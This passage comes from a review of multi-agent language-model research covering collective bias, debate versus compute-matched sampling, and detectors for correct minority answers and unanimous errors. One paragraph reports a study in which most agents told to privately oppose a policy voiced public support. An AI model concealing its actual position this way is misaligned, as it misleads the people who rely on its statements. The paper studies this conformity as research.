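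An agent in this game remembers only its last five meetings, so it has 1,365 possible histories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every history, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. This takes far less computation than querying the model at every meeting, and the results closely matched those of direct runs.

Larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

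| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches on either word can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance has less effect in a large one, where a slight tendency in how agents react to past meetings determines the result. Group size has the same effect on a vote in Condorcet's theorem.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse a preference, as when a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay". One agent's first choice didn't reliably predict which word a group would settle on. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled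 on "her" and groups of the other two models settled on "his".

Flint and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment, meaning that they differ from the preferences of single agents. No word is correct, so the results concern agreement and bias, not accuracy. Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Still, the experiments show that testing one agent or a small group may miss a bias that appears only in larger groups.

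Group size made no clear difference in a study of public conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used groups of 20 agents, 16 of which were told to oppose a policy privately. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of these agents still made neutral or supportive statements in public. YS reports that the results were stable for groups of 10 to 40. But only eight agents spoke in each discussion round of the main experiment. If that number stayed the same, agents in the largest groups read no more messages than those in the smallest, so it would be unsurprising to find no effect of size. The policies also had no correct answer, so the study could not measure how group size affects accuracy.

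### More agents or just more samples

Studies that do measure accuracy face another problem, because larger debates use far more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent samples one debate would pay for. If K agents answer over T rounds, including the private one, and read only the previous round's messages, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the response's share of the tokens in a single sample. With three rounds and r = 0.5, a debate costs as much as 35 samples for five agents, 120 for ten and 960 for 30. The cost grows roughly with the square of the group size because every agent reads every other.

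Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore divides a debate's gain over a single answer into three parts:

- the gain from voting on K private samples
- the further gain from voting on as many samples as the debate's tokens would buy
- the difference between the debate and that larger vote, which is the effect of coordination

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate scored 4.5 points above a single agent on average but about 3 points below a vote on five samples. Debate also used more tokens than that vote, and a larger vote using the same number of tokens as debate might have scored even higher.

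An audit of nine published studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the system did not beat repeated samples. On average, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate than repeated samples or systems with a matched budget. The systems and matching rules varied, so these figures describe the nine studies and are not an estimate for debate in general.

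Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran debates with an open-weight model, and on MMLU-Pro they scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. All the agents had the same question and no private evidence, so their messages couldn't add information about the answer. The messages could only help an agent make better use of what it already had, which more samples or longer reasoning can also do.

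Discussion can help more when each agent holds different evidence. In the Hidden Profile task, each agent had part of the information needed. Debate was more accurate than a vote with a smaller budget, but less accurate than both a control with mismatched message content and guessing among the four options. The agents could combine their evidence but did so poorly.

Adding agents can make divided evidence harder to combine. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes the Flag Game, in which each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 agents split between two answers. More agents can supply more evidence for the right answer but also more support for a rival one. This is one run from a company's own account of its research, so it shows that a larger group can do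 worse but not how often. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, which used much smaller groups, correct minorities prevailed less often in the larger ones, which suggests a related danger.

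## When a correct minority should overrule the majority

When three agents split two to one, the vote reveals that someone is wrong but not who. A correct minority can sometimes persuade the others, though in Pitre and colleagues' debates it lost more often than it won, even in groups of three. Some researchers therefore examine the finished debate and decide afterwards whether to return the minority's answer. (Confidence-weighted debate, by contrast, gives some agents more influence during the discussion.)

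### The rule for a split vote

Let q be the probability that the minority is right, given everything observable about the debate. If there are only two possible answers and one must be right, the majority is right with probability 1 − q, so overruling it improves expected accuracy only when q is above 1/2. With more than two options, both sides may be wrong, so overruling the majority improves expected accuracy whenever the minority's answer is more likely to be right than the majority's, even if q is below 1/2.

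The count alone can't justify overruling if the agents are independent, equally accurate and right more than half the time. Something else has to favour the minority, such as an argument that nobody in the majority answered. Suppose the minority is right in a share π of two-answer splits. A detector flags a share h of these correct minorities and a share f of the wrong ones. As with debate itself, overruling the flagged majorities pays only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, which requires

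h/f > (1 − π)/π.

When a vote is split between two answers, overruling the majority improves accuracy only if the minority is right in more than half of the overruled votes. Suppose the majority is right in 70 of 100 such votes, and a detector flags the votes in which to overrule it. If the detector flags 20 of the 30 correct minorities and 15 of the 70 wrong ones, the number of correct decisions rises from 70 to 75. If it flags 25 of the wrong ones instead of 15, the number falls to 65, because only 20 of its 45 flags are correct. It still flags correct minorities at almost twice the rate of wrong ones (67% against 36%), but because wrong minorities are more common, the rate would have to be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as high.

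When a question has more than two possible answers, replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy. A method can therefore raise accuracy even if most of its replacements are wrong, as long as it changes more votes from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### Minority Sentinel

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from the records of 1,754 debates on six benchmarks. In each debate, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered privately, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Voting therefore discarded a correct answer in about one in ten of all the debates.

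The lone agent was right in 14% of the splits on WinoGrande and 47% on CommonsenseQA. By the rule for two answers, h/f would have to exceed 6.1 on WinoGrande but only 1.1 on CommonsenseQA. These rates may not be typical, because the agents split on 76 of the 137 GSM8K questions, even though GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% on that benchmark in Wynn and colleagues' experiment.

For each split, the detector uses 22 features of the debate. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the vote, including how many different answers the agents started with. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides without the answer key and scores their reasoning. It also checks, for example, whether the lone agent found an error in the majority's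 argument.

LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, then learns from splits with known answers how these features relate to a correct minority, and outputs an estimate of q. He and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the splits and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested it on every split. They overruled the majority when the estimate passed a threshold, which they chose separately for each benchmark. If the estimates were accurate and there were only two answers, the best threshold would be 0.5. But a single threshold for all six benchmarks raised accuracy only when it was at least 0.61, which suggests that the program overestimated how likely minorities were to be correct.

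| Method | Correct overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| GPT-4o's reasoning scores with a threshold | 7 | 3 | +0.2 points |
| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's features | 32 | 7 | +1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

Minority Sentinel recovered 1.7 of the ten points that voting had lost. It did best on GSM8K, where it overruled the majority 11 times and was right every time. On CommonsenseQA, where lone agents were right most often, it overruled the majority five times and was right only three times.

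The measured gain is probably too high because He and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure it. When they used one threshold for all the benchmarks, also chosen this way, the gain was 1.1 points. They found a gain with each of 20 random training seeds, but those gains have the same problem if they chose the thresholds for each run in the same way.

However, the losses in the table may be too large. Always following the lone agent gives 175 correct and 511 wrong overrulings, which add up to all 686 splits. Either one side was right in every split, which is unlikely on questions with several options, or the losses include cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

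He et al. attribute the judge's poor result to blind spots that the judge, GPT-4o, shares with the agents. But the judge ruled on every split without labelled examples to show how cautious it should be. When the researchers applied a tuned threshold to the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides, they got a small gain. The judge may therefore have failed partly because it overruled the majority too readily.

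The detector's extra information comes from the answer key to past splits, which shows how often each pattern of behaviour accompanied a correct minority. The behavioural features come from the same debate, so they don't add evidence about the question itself. In six of the nine wrong overrulings, a mistaken lone agent had behaved much like a correct one.

These patterns may differ for other agents and tasks. The study didn't test the detector on a benchmark or set of agents absent from its training data, and it leaves larger groups to future work. Setting the threshold for a new benchmark would also require labelled splits. The paper reports no token counts. The full version of the detector needs an extra GPT-4o call for each split, but the version without GPT-4o's features should add little computation to the debate.

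A smaller labelled set can at least help decide whether to depart from a plain majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes using one to choose between majority voting and filters that discount agreement among judges whose errors are correlated.

### Auditing where the reasoning diverges

In the party example, the two sides' calculations differ only in whether they include the food at the first venue. A judge that reads every response in full has to find this difference among all the steps the agents share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the difference before judging.

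Their program, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

1. It divides each response into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree, so that shared reasoning forms a trunk and disagreements form branches.
3. At each fork, an auditor model reads the question, the last shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses a branch.
4. The program follows the chosen branch to the next fork and finally to an answer. It can also keep several branches open and compare them at the end.

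The auditor also receives the number of agents supporting each branch, so it could learn to follow the majority. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues train it on forks where one branch leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one, as labeled from the answer key. They balance the examples so that a branch's support is a poor predictor of whether it is correct.

The auditor was tested with three-agent groups of small Llama and Qwen models. In ordinary debates on GSM8K, MATH, AMC (competition mathematics) and MMLU, average accuracy was 56.3% with a vote, 55.9% with a model judge and 59.9% with the auditor. The auditor's gain over the vote was smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.4 to 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

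When the initial majority on GSM8K was wrong but a minority was correct, the auditor recovered the correct answer in 65.4% of cases. It kept 97.3% of correct majority answers. The judge recovered only 6.7% of correct minority answers and kept 89.6% of correct majority answers, so it was more likely to overrule a correct majority than a wrong one. A model that solved the question afresh recovered 34.7% of correct minority answers and kept 76.9% of correct majority answers.

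This comparison favours the auditor because it had special training and the judge didn't. A separate experiment on factual questions included an auditor that was prompted but not trained. The question counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the reported rates. On each benchmark, the vote was wrong on about 287 questions that at least one agent answered correctly.

| Benchmark and method | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes spoiled | Net gain |
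|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, judge | 147 | 131 | 16 |
| MuSiQue, untrained auditor | 124 | 63 | 61 |
| MuSiQue, trained auditor | 186 | 80 | 106 |
| TriviaQA, judge | 152 | 192 | −40 |
| TriviaQA, untrained auditor | 105 | 73 | 32 |
| TriviaQA, trained auditor | 137 | 32 | 105 |

The untrained auditor corrected fewer wrong votes than the judge but overturned far fewer correct ones, so comparing local steps seems to help even without labelled data. Training raised the net gain from 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points on MuSiQue and from 1.1 to 3.5 on TriviaQA. When the trained auditor overruled the vote, its new answer was right only 26% of the time on MuSiQue and 39% on TriviaQA. Accuracy still rose because many of its wrong answers replaced answers that were already wrong.

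Like Minority Sentinel, the auditor works with what the agents wrote. It usually comes from the same model family as the agents, so it may accept a false step for the same reason they did. But noticing that a calculation leaves out the food may still be easier than remembering to include it while solving the problem.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on questions from the same kinds of task as the tests. AMC comes closest to an unseen benchmark, since the mathematics training data came from GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy on AMC rose by 3.9 to 5.7 points. The experiments with different agents don't show that one trained auditor can be reused across models, because the auditor usually came from the same model family as the agents.

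The auditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge and 2,046 for solving the question again. These figures cover only the final decision, not the debate or the auditor's training.

### Fresh solutions from other models

Models that haven't read the debate can supply more independent evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers per question from Qwen3-235B. In one method, a panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved each question separately, and the panel's most common answer determined which of the 12 was chosen. On 674 olympiad problems, this method chose a correct answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a vote among the 12 answers and 62.2% for choosing by one model's scores. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 12 included one would have reached 79.1%.

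The method requires no labelled data, but every panel member has to solve the question in full. Part of the gain may come from the panel's stronger models rather than its independence. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, another mathematics competition, the panel's own majority was right 70.0% of the time, while choosing a correct answer whenever Qwen produced one would have scored only 56.7%. Models from different families still share some errors, so the panel will confirm the group's wrong answer when it makes the same mistake.

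### When every agent gives the same wrong answer

Minority Sentinel and AgentAuditor can only choose among the answers that agents have given. If five agents all answer 8 to the party question, there is no minority to prefer, even if their reasoning differs. Nor can either method correct a split in which both sides are wrong. When the vote was wrong in Yang and colleagues' experiments, no agent had the right answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. The three agents agreed on 40% of the MuSiQue questions, and 62% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

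Liu calculates how often M models will agree on a wrong answer. If each model is right with probability p on a question, and a model that errs chooses a particular popular wrong answer with probability s, the probability of wrong unanimity is the average over questions of

(1 − p)ᴹsᴹ.

Questions that are hard for every model raise this average sharply. Similarly, agents unanimously approved bad proposals more often when most of them missed the flaws.

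In Liu's tests, the four-model panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of the AIME 2024 problems, 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The panel answered only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which is low for models of this strength, so errors in reading or marking the answers may have inflated the 14.3% figure.

An outside check can supply evidence that none of the agents had. For the party question, a short program could calculate the cost of each venue for 8 guests. It would return $240 and $200, which rules out 8 however many agents agree on it. But if an agent writes the program and again leaves out the food, both costs come out at $200 and 8 passes the check. Running code catches errors in calculation, but not a misreading of the question that the program repeats.

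Retrieval can test facts in a similar way. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied 746 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA on which eight samples from Qwen3-8B all agreed. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a harder medical test, MedXpertQA, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

For each unanimous answer, the model wrote search queries for evidence against it. A program retrieved up to eight documents, and the eight samples answered again after reading them. The group's answer changed in 14.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 4.2% of those where it had been right. The documents seem to have caused these changes, because the same challenge without documents changed no answers, and unrelated documents changed at most 1% of answers.

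Those percentages amount to about 14 wrong groups and 27 right ones, so replacing the answer whenever the group changed its position would have lowered accuracy. The ratio h/f is 3.3, but with 646 right groups and 100 wrong ones, it would have to exceed 6.5 for replacement to raise accuracy.

The check is more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues combined the share of samples that kept their answer with a measure of how well the samples' original reasons supported one another, and used labelled questions to set a cutoff. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% when it answered every unanimous question. The check used a median of 4,381 output tokens per question.

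About 86 of the 100 wrong groups kept their answer. The documents came from outside, but the same model wrote the queries and judged the results, so its misconception could affect both. Documents can also be false, though the warning about unreliable context may help with that. The three models had only 8 billion parameters each, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave up right answers far more readily than Qwen. Still, outside evidence can help where another vote doesn't. Manrique and colleagues, whose models usually shared the same wrong answer on legal questions, also conclude that improvement must come from better models or grounding rather than consensus.

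Once a check has established the right answer, correcting a single agent may not be enough. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) models a group as 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. An ordinary update replaces one copy with the majority value of three randomly sampled copies. At the start, that majority value is wrong about 96% of the time. A check replaces one randomly chosen copy with the verified value.

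Nine checks in a row bring the expected number of wrong copies just below half, but the group can still return to the wrong answer by chance. In the model, it takes 23 checks to reach a 95% probability that every copy ends up correct, partly because random checks often revisit the same copy. Checking each copy once takes 16. If the system can send the verified value to every copy, one lookup is enough.

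These figures are based on the assumption that an agent treats a verified value like any other report, but a real agent might recognise a sound calculation and keep it. Gupta also collected 13,392 responses from two language models to compare different timings for the same number of checks, and found no clear difference between the timings.
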